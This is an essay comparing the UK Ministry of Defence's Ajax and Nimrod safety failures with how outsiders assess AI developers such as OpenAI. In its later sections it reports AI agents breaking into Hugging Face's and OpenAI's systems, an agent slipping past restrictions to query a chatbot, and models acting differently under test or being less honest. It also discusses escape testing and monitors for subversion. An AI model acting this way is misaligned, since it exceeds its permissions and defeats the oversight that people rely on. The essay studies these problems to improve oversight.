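The Ministry responded mainly by improving the routes for raising warnings. Dstl can now take technical and safety concerns to the Ministry's chief scientific adviser, and a separate mechanism is supposed to alert senior officials to safety problems that may affect a programme. The Ministry also accepted that Dstl and the agency should work together better. By 2023 ministers believed the noise and vibration problems were solved and the programme had begun to recover.

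### Exercise Titan Storm

In early November 2025 the Ministry declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, meaning the Army could begin to use it on operations. The day before, Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, had asked five senior people for reassurance about its safety, including the National Armaments Director, who had been in post for about three weeks. Felstead (2026) reported in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* that Pollard received a false reassurance that the problems were in the past.

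Just over a week after the declaration, the Army took Ajax on Exercise Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain. It halted the exercise after eight days because soldiers had symptoms consistent with noise and vibration injuries. Some accounts put the number of soldiers with symptoms at 33 and others at 35. Portal Obronny's *Ajax nie był bezpieczny?*, a Polish report, explains that two of the 35 had symptoms unrelated to the vehicle.

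Senior personnel had told Pollard that the Ajax vehicle was "demonstrably safe", according to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*. A ministerial review found that the advice he received did not reflect the full extent of the known safety risk. Pollard told MPs that people had raised problems but that these "were not being elevated to an appropriate level", Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’* reported. The Ministry removed the official in charge of the programme, suspended the declaration and gave oversight to the National Armaments Director.

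The Ministry had introduced its new routes for warnings by then, but they did not work in this case. A new route helps only if the person who receives a warning understands it. A note that vibration readings are high on some vehicles could be routine or mean that crews will fall ill, and a recipient who can't tell the difference will tend to accept the interpretation that lets the programme continue. The people briefing the minister can therefore fail to recognise a danger that many junior engineers know about.

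In March 2026 Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly of Defence Equipment and Support told the Public Accounts Committee that the Ministry considered Ajax safe "when maintained and operated as designed", in the words of Shephard Media's *UK MoD clears British Army’s Ajax*. nen.press' *Dither and Delay* reports that MPs on the committee concluded the Ministry had unrealistic expectations of how soldiers could operate the vehicle safely. Their criticism was fair, because armoured crews work tired, in the dark and over bad ground, and a vehicle that is safe only in ideal conditions isn't safe for that work.

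The Army's investigators reported in April that the symptoms had "no single causal mechanism", and the Ministry decided to restart the programme in phases, according to Shephard Media's *UK plans to adopt “phased approach to restarting” British Army Ajax programme*. Nobody in the Ministry seems to have had a full explanation before the exercise. But the Army did not need to know the cause to keep soldiers out of the vehicles, only to treat the earlier injuries as an unsolved problem.

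### What Simcock found

Jonathan Simcock, an engineer and former head of the government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority, published his review of the Ajax programme on 30 November 2026. He found "a plethora of design and build-quality issues" that made the vehicles unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. He also wrote that leaders "failed to respond appropriately" and often disregarded staff's concerns, according to LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reported that he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers.

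Simcock observed that many of the failings Sheldon found remained "despite a complete leadership crew change". He concluded that the causes lay more in the culture and the system than in individuals' poor decisions. Haddon-Cave named ten people over the Nimrod, and the Ministry removed one over Ajax. If Simcock is right, replacing people will not be enough unless their successors face different pressures.

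Yeni Akit's Turkish newspaper report *Altay Tankı gümbür gümbür gelirken ünlü tank projesinde kriz patladı* says Simcock called the culture one of toxic positivity, a habit of ignoring, suppressing or denying unwelcome evidence. Newsbomb's Greek report *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax* says the commander of British land forces had warned that Ajax was not ready. That is hard to reconcile with Felstead's account, in which Pollard asked the commander of the Field Army, among others, for reassurance. The commander may have warned about readiness in general and not about safety.

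The poor build quality points to a different weakness from the unheeded warnings. Someone on the Ministry's side had to inspect and accept each vehicle, and the agency had taken delivery of 95 by March 2025. It may have accepted poor ones because it had too few competent inspectors, or because competent inspectors were under pressure to meet a delivery target. The Ministry could find out which by asking the inspectors what they recorded at the time.

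The government decided to keep Ajax and added £2.2 billion to its budget, bringing the total to about £8.5 billion. The extra money mainly pays for support that the Ministry had always planned to buy. Pollard said the new arrangement would reward the company for reliability and quality instead of for supplying spare parts. This is a sensible incentive, but the Ministry will have to decide whether the design, the maintenance or the crew caused each breakdown. Without engineers of its own, it would have to rely on the company's explanation.

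### The National Armaments Director

The Ministry's latest reorganisation puts buying under one person. Rupert Pearce took up the new post of National Armaments Director in October 2025, and described the job to MPs as running "procurement, delivery, innovation and supply-chain management". It combines eight separate procurement budgets, and Defence Equipment and Support is now part of his group.

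The reorganisation might help with the problem Gray identified, in which the armed services each ordered more than the Ministry could afford. In 2023 the House of Commons Defence Committee also found that many causes of failed purchases lay outside Defence Equipment and Support, though it saw "major issues" there too. A single director can make the services choose between projects, and can protect engineering posts if he thinks they matter. But the reorganisation does not add any engineers, and the Defence Safety Authority reported that many of the new arrangements for governing safety were still largely untested at the end of March 2026.

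Four of the five officials who gave evidence to the Public Accounts Committee that month had been in their posts for less than eight months. Some turnover is normal during a reorganisation, and they may all have had long experience elsewhere in defence. But King noted in 2021 that people in the Ajax programme typically changed posts every two to three years, and Haddon-Cave had criticised two-year postings in 2009. The Ministry has changed its structure several times since then without doing much about how long people stay in post.

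According to Yeni Akit, the Ministry said after Simcock's report that it must become a better customer, one that sets clearer requirements and questions more. It had promised much the same in December 2021.

### How anyone could tell

The Ministry could show that it has rebuilt its expertise by publishing, for each project team, how many safety-critical posts it has, how many suitably qualified and experienced people fill them, and how long each has been in post. Nuclear operators keep a similar baseline. The Ministry would have to withhold some details of sensitive projects, but totals for each kind of equipment would reveal little.

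To find out whether its teams have become better at catching bad work, the Ministry would need to count how often they reject work and have an outside engineer check some of what they accept. Staffing figures would not measure this, and rejections alone are not enough, since a team may reject a lot of work because it is competent or because its supplier is poor. Suppose a supplier submits evidence on 100 hazards, and the evidence on 24 of them has serious faults. A team that rejects 5 of the 24 and accepts the other 19 has caught 21 per cent. If a few years later it catches 20 of 24, or 83 per cent, that would be good evidence that it has improved.

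The Ministry should also record how long it takes to act on technical warnings. On Ajax, about ten months passed between Dstl's first doubts about the calculator and a ban on moving the vehicles. The new routes are working if warnings now lead to a decision within days and anyone who overrules one has to write down an engineering reason. The Ministry should also record warnings that turn out to be wrong, or managers will learn to treat every warning as an exaggeration.

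There are a few signs that someone can now refuse to continue unsafe work. The Defence Safety Authority says that Defence Equipment and Support has stopped some activity to preserve safety, which has reduced military capability. The authority fairly presents this as evidence that the agency is managing its staff shortage but has not solved it. Stopping is still an improvement, because the Nimrod team carried on without the people to do the work properly.

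The clearest evidence that the Ministry has rebuilt its expertise would be a case in which its own engineers found a serious fault in new equipment and delayed delivery before anyone was hurt. Ajax could provide one. General Dynamics now sends Pollard's office a quality report every 30 days. If the Ministry's inspectors examined the same vehicles and published their results beside the company's, outsiders could see how many faults the Ministry was finding for itself.

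## Whether the same problem faces those who assess AI developers

The Ministry's regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. In September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, proposed something similar for AI. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models.

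OpenAI wanted this documentation ideally to amount to a safety case. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that AI companies could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November.

OpenAI draws its comparison with aviation and nuclear power in general. The closer parallel, with the Ministry and the Nimrod, is an inference from the facts of the two cases. For both the Ministry and the people who assess AI developers, one difficulty is that the company that built the system also writes the argument that it is safe.

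### Who reviews an AI safety case

Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists these managers as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

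The automatic pause is the most promising of these rules, because it doesn't depend on a manager being willing to stop the work. On Ajax, the Ministry took 52 days to ban vehicles from moving after its own scientists reported the error in the noise calculator. But an automatic pause works only if the monitoring system raises an alert.

The vetoes are less reassuring, because the Nimrod team could also have rejected its safety case, and several signatures add little if each manager assumes that another has read the evidence. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI would replace its head of safety with one executive over both research and safety. If the person with the safety veto now reports to that executive, the arrangement resembles the Ministry's decision to let the Nimrod team leader act as his own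 project engineer. The September guidelines still give a head of safety a separate veto, so the two roles may not have merged completely.

An internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sit above these managers. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group and are overseen by the committee, which leaves open how often either examines a safety case. The committee is the nearest equivalent to a nuclear company's board, which ONR treats as the ultimate intelligent customer. To do that job, its members would need advisers who don't work for the managers the committee is questioning.

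The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's November post describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and then to use by the public.

A reviewer would need technical expertise to assess, for example, the claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet. OpenAI tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. A manager with no technical training could ask whether any of them succeeded, but it takes an expert to ask whether the attacking models tried as hard as they could, or whether the tests covered every service that the model in training interacts with. Full coverage matters because in September, an agent (a model that carries out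 tasks with software tools) got through a gap in the company's restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best-documented outside review of an AI developer concerns an earlier and larger escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, describes how outsiders examined the attack.

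Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine of the company's researchers and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in an early report that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a broader search. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Unlike QinetiQ's representative on the Nimrod safety case, they were good reviewers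 who noticed what was missing, asked for it and checked what they received.

Even so, they could read very little of the evidence themselves. If all three worked ten hours a day on site, they had 180 hours between them. A transcript of one million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) is about 750,000 words long and takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Together they could have read three or four transcripts of that length, and many of the 1,300 were several times longer.

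They therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR reported that its analysis agents made mistakes, such as leaving out a large amount of data from an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which isn't normally a concern with the instruments an engineer uses to check a fuel tank. METR could not rule out that its agents had lied.

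OpenAI also decided what the investigation covered. The dates it set excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. One researcher suggested that the agents had cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to work together in some situations. Testing this was out of scope, although it might have explained much of what happened. The investigators also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which they had not seen before it was published.

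METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. A public body would need a large budget to buy the same access. METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

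After the investigation, METR said a proper inquiry into the causes of such an incident needs complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data for similar incidents, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR had some of this in August.

### The embedded assessors

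In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Between them, the four organisations will examine how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models.

| Reviewer | Time | What it can see | A limit on its work |
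|---|---|---|---|
| METR, with Redwood Research | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers | OpenAI chose the dates in scope |
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |

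The new reviews are much longer than METR's investigation. Apollo's team has 480 person-days, assuming 20 working days a month, compared with 18 for METR's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors.

It will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims make up much of a safety case, and each could be wrong for different reasons.

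The third claim has the same weakness as using the Nimrod's thirty years of safe flying as evidence. Suppose Apollo examines 10,000 sessions in which employees used a model and finds no attempt at subversion. By the calculation used for the Nimrod's record, that is good evidence that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. But if employees run a million sessions a month, a rate just below that would mean nearly 300 attempts a month. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt it saw.

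Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in more detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential information. Transluce takes no payment, controls the rest of its report, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full version. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, though it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

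Critics thought OpenAI had gone back on its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

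Assessors are seriously limited if they can speak only to people the company nominates, because those who know about a problem, like the Nimrod's mechanics at Kinloss, are often not the ones a company would think to choose.

"Embedded" also means something different here than in nuclear regulation. ONR's embedded contractors work inside the organisation that relies on their judgement. The AI assessors work inside the company they are judging, much as a Ministry engineer might visit a factory, but no equivalent of the Ministry relies on their report. The public can read most of it and the board's committee can read all of it, but of the two only the committee has any direct say over OpenAI's decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

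### What the new rules require

Governments are beginning to demand outside checks on AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, has had powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on them. Developers assess the "systemic" risks of their most powerful models themselves, but the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The Commission would still need staff who could choose the experts, tell them what to look for and decide whether their findings justified a fine.

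Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of auditors. Leading American AI companies promised independent assessments when they signed the White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026, and OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping that promise. The accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked an assessor's questions could end the arrangement.

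Some important risks may fall outside the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might evade oversight. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Whether a regulator could have examined that model before the attack would have depended on how it interpreted the coverage of internal models.

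California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". To win, the state will probably have to find experts who can explain the company's systems to a court and don't depend on the company for work.

OpenAI itself has asked for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI also wants international standards, partly because technical capacity varies so much between countries. The company named the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the institutions that could help. International standards would save a small country from inventing its own tests, but it would still need people who could tell whether a company had passed them.

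The companies may also write the standards for judging their own work. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

OpenAI's latest proposal shows how hard it could be to set an AI standard independently. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, says the company wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests.

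OpenAI published scores for its own models, but it calculated them with internal software and outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The Ministry similarly relied on the manufacturer's exposure calculator for Ajax until Dstl found the error in it.

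### Where the assessors come from

The EU AI Office, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are three of the bodies that would have to do this checking for governments. Their total staff numbers, like the Ministry's, would be a poor guide to their expertise.

Some of the expertise has come from outside government. In an undated early account, Apollo Research says the British institute contracted it to develop tests for deception. At the time, Apollo was also testing one of OpenAI's products for weaknesses and advising another AI company. Apollo now has a team inside OpenAI. It may treat all its clients fairly, but the institute and the companies were drawing on the same small group of specialists, much as the Ministry came to depend on QinetiQ.

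People also move from the assessors to the developers. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who described their careers in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped to lead its safety case programme. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. Three careers are too few to show how common such moves are, and it is unclear from the letter what part pay played. But Wang's move is the kind of loss to industry that Haddon-Cave described.

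Her move may also have improved OpenAI's safety cases, because an author who has worked for a government institute knows what an outside reviewer will ask. But the institute had to replace her, and a frontier AI company can probably offer more money, as well as access to models that no government owns.

### Who can judge the auditors

An auditor's report is useful to a regulator only if somebody can judge its quality. Officials running California's registry would have to decide who is competent, and officials in Illinois will have to decide in 2028 whether an audit that found nothing was thorough or careless. Registry staff could check qualifications and conflicts of interest fairly easily, but unless someone also sampled the technical work, they would repeat the mistake of the audits that checked signatures on Nimrod paperwork.

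A regulator with few experts could still estimate how many faults remain undiscovered in a model by having two auditors examine it separately. Suppose the first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, which suggests that she finds about half of all the faults there are. Her 10 would then be about half of the total, so the model would have about 20. Together the auditors found 16, which would leave about 4 undiscovered.

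The estimate is too low if both auditors overlook the same kinds of fault, which is likely if they trained at the same companies and use the same tools. Somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same fault. The regulator would therefore need some expertise, but much less than repeating either audit would take. OpenAI's four assessors are examining mostly different things, so it will be hard to tell from their results which of them is best at finding faults.

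### How far the comparison with the Ministry goes

The comparison is closest on access to information. OpenAI has the models, the training data and the people who made the choices, and outsiders know only what the company shows them. OpenAI is less likely than the Nimrod project team was to lack expertise, because it employs people who understand its models as well as anyone does. Its managers are more likely to fail by not listening to these people.

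Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work openly with outside experts. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't judge which account of the dismissals is right. But even if OpenAI's is, employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less.

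The comparison is weaker for the customer's role. The Ministry chooses what to buy and can refuse to pay for it, whereas a regulator neither specifies an AI model nor buys it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, so it had no chance to reject the safety case for them. An AI developer is more like a nuclear operator than an arms manufacturer, because it runs the system it has built and has to justify doing so. ONR doesn't buy power stations either, but it can regulate them because operators need its permission and it has enough experts to question what they submit. An AI regulator would need similar powers and staff.

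Some specialists doubt that safety cases will work for AI in their present form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsiders the foundations of AI safety cases, drawing on the long use of safety cases in other safety-critical industries. Its definition of a safety case also covers a system only "in a given context". A transport helicopter has a limited list of uses, but the public will use a general-purpose model for things that nobody has listed.

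OpenAI avoids part of this difficulty by writing its safety cases about training, which takes place in a sealed computer system that the company controls. A reviewer can examine that system much as an engineer examines a fuel tank. Thezvi thought OpenAI's guidelines might not be enough, but would be a great improvement if the company followed them in full.

AI is easier to assess than aircraft in one way, because a reviewer can run a model thousands of times and compare the results, whereas nobody can destroy a fleet of Nimrods to find out how often the duct starts a fire. But Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, a problem that does not arise when inspecting a fuel pipe.

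Because AI develops quickly, reviewers also need findings about one model to apply to the next. Within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a successor ready to assess, which it decided not to release because the model was less honest with users and more likely to exceed its instructions. At that pace, several new models could appear during Apollo's four-month assessment. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors' work will be "complementing our safety cases". It can do so only if its findings carry over to new models.

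In defence, an engineer's knowledge of an aircraft grows more valuable the longer she stays, which is why Haddon-Cave objected to two-year postings. Suppose, by contrast, that a fifth of an AI researcher's knowledge of training methods goes out of date every six months. Two years after she left a developer for a regulator, only 41 per cent of it would be current (0.8⁴), unless she had kept up through close contact with developers. Short secondments from industry would keep a regulator's knowledge fresher, but secondees would regularly judge the work of recent colleagues. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. If a regulator made the researcher wait a year before reviewing her old employer, 36 per cent of her knowledge of training methods would, on the same assumption, be out of date before she began.
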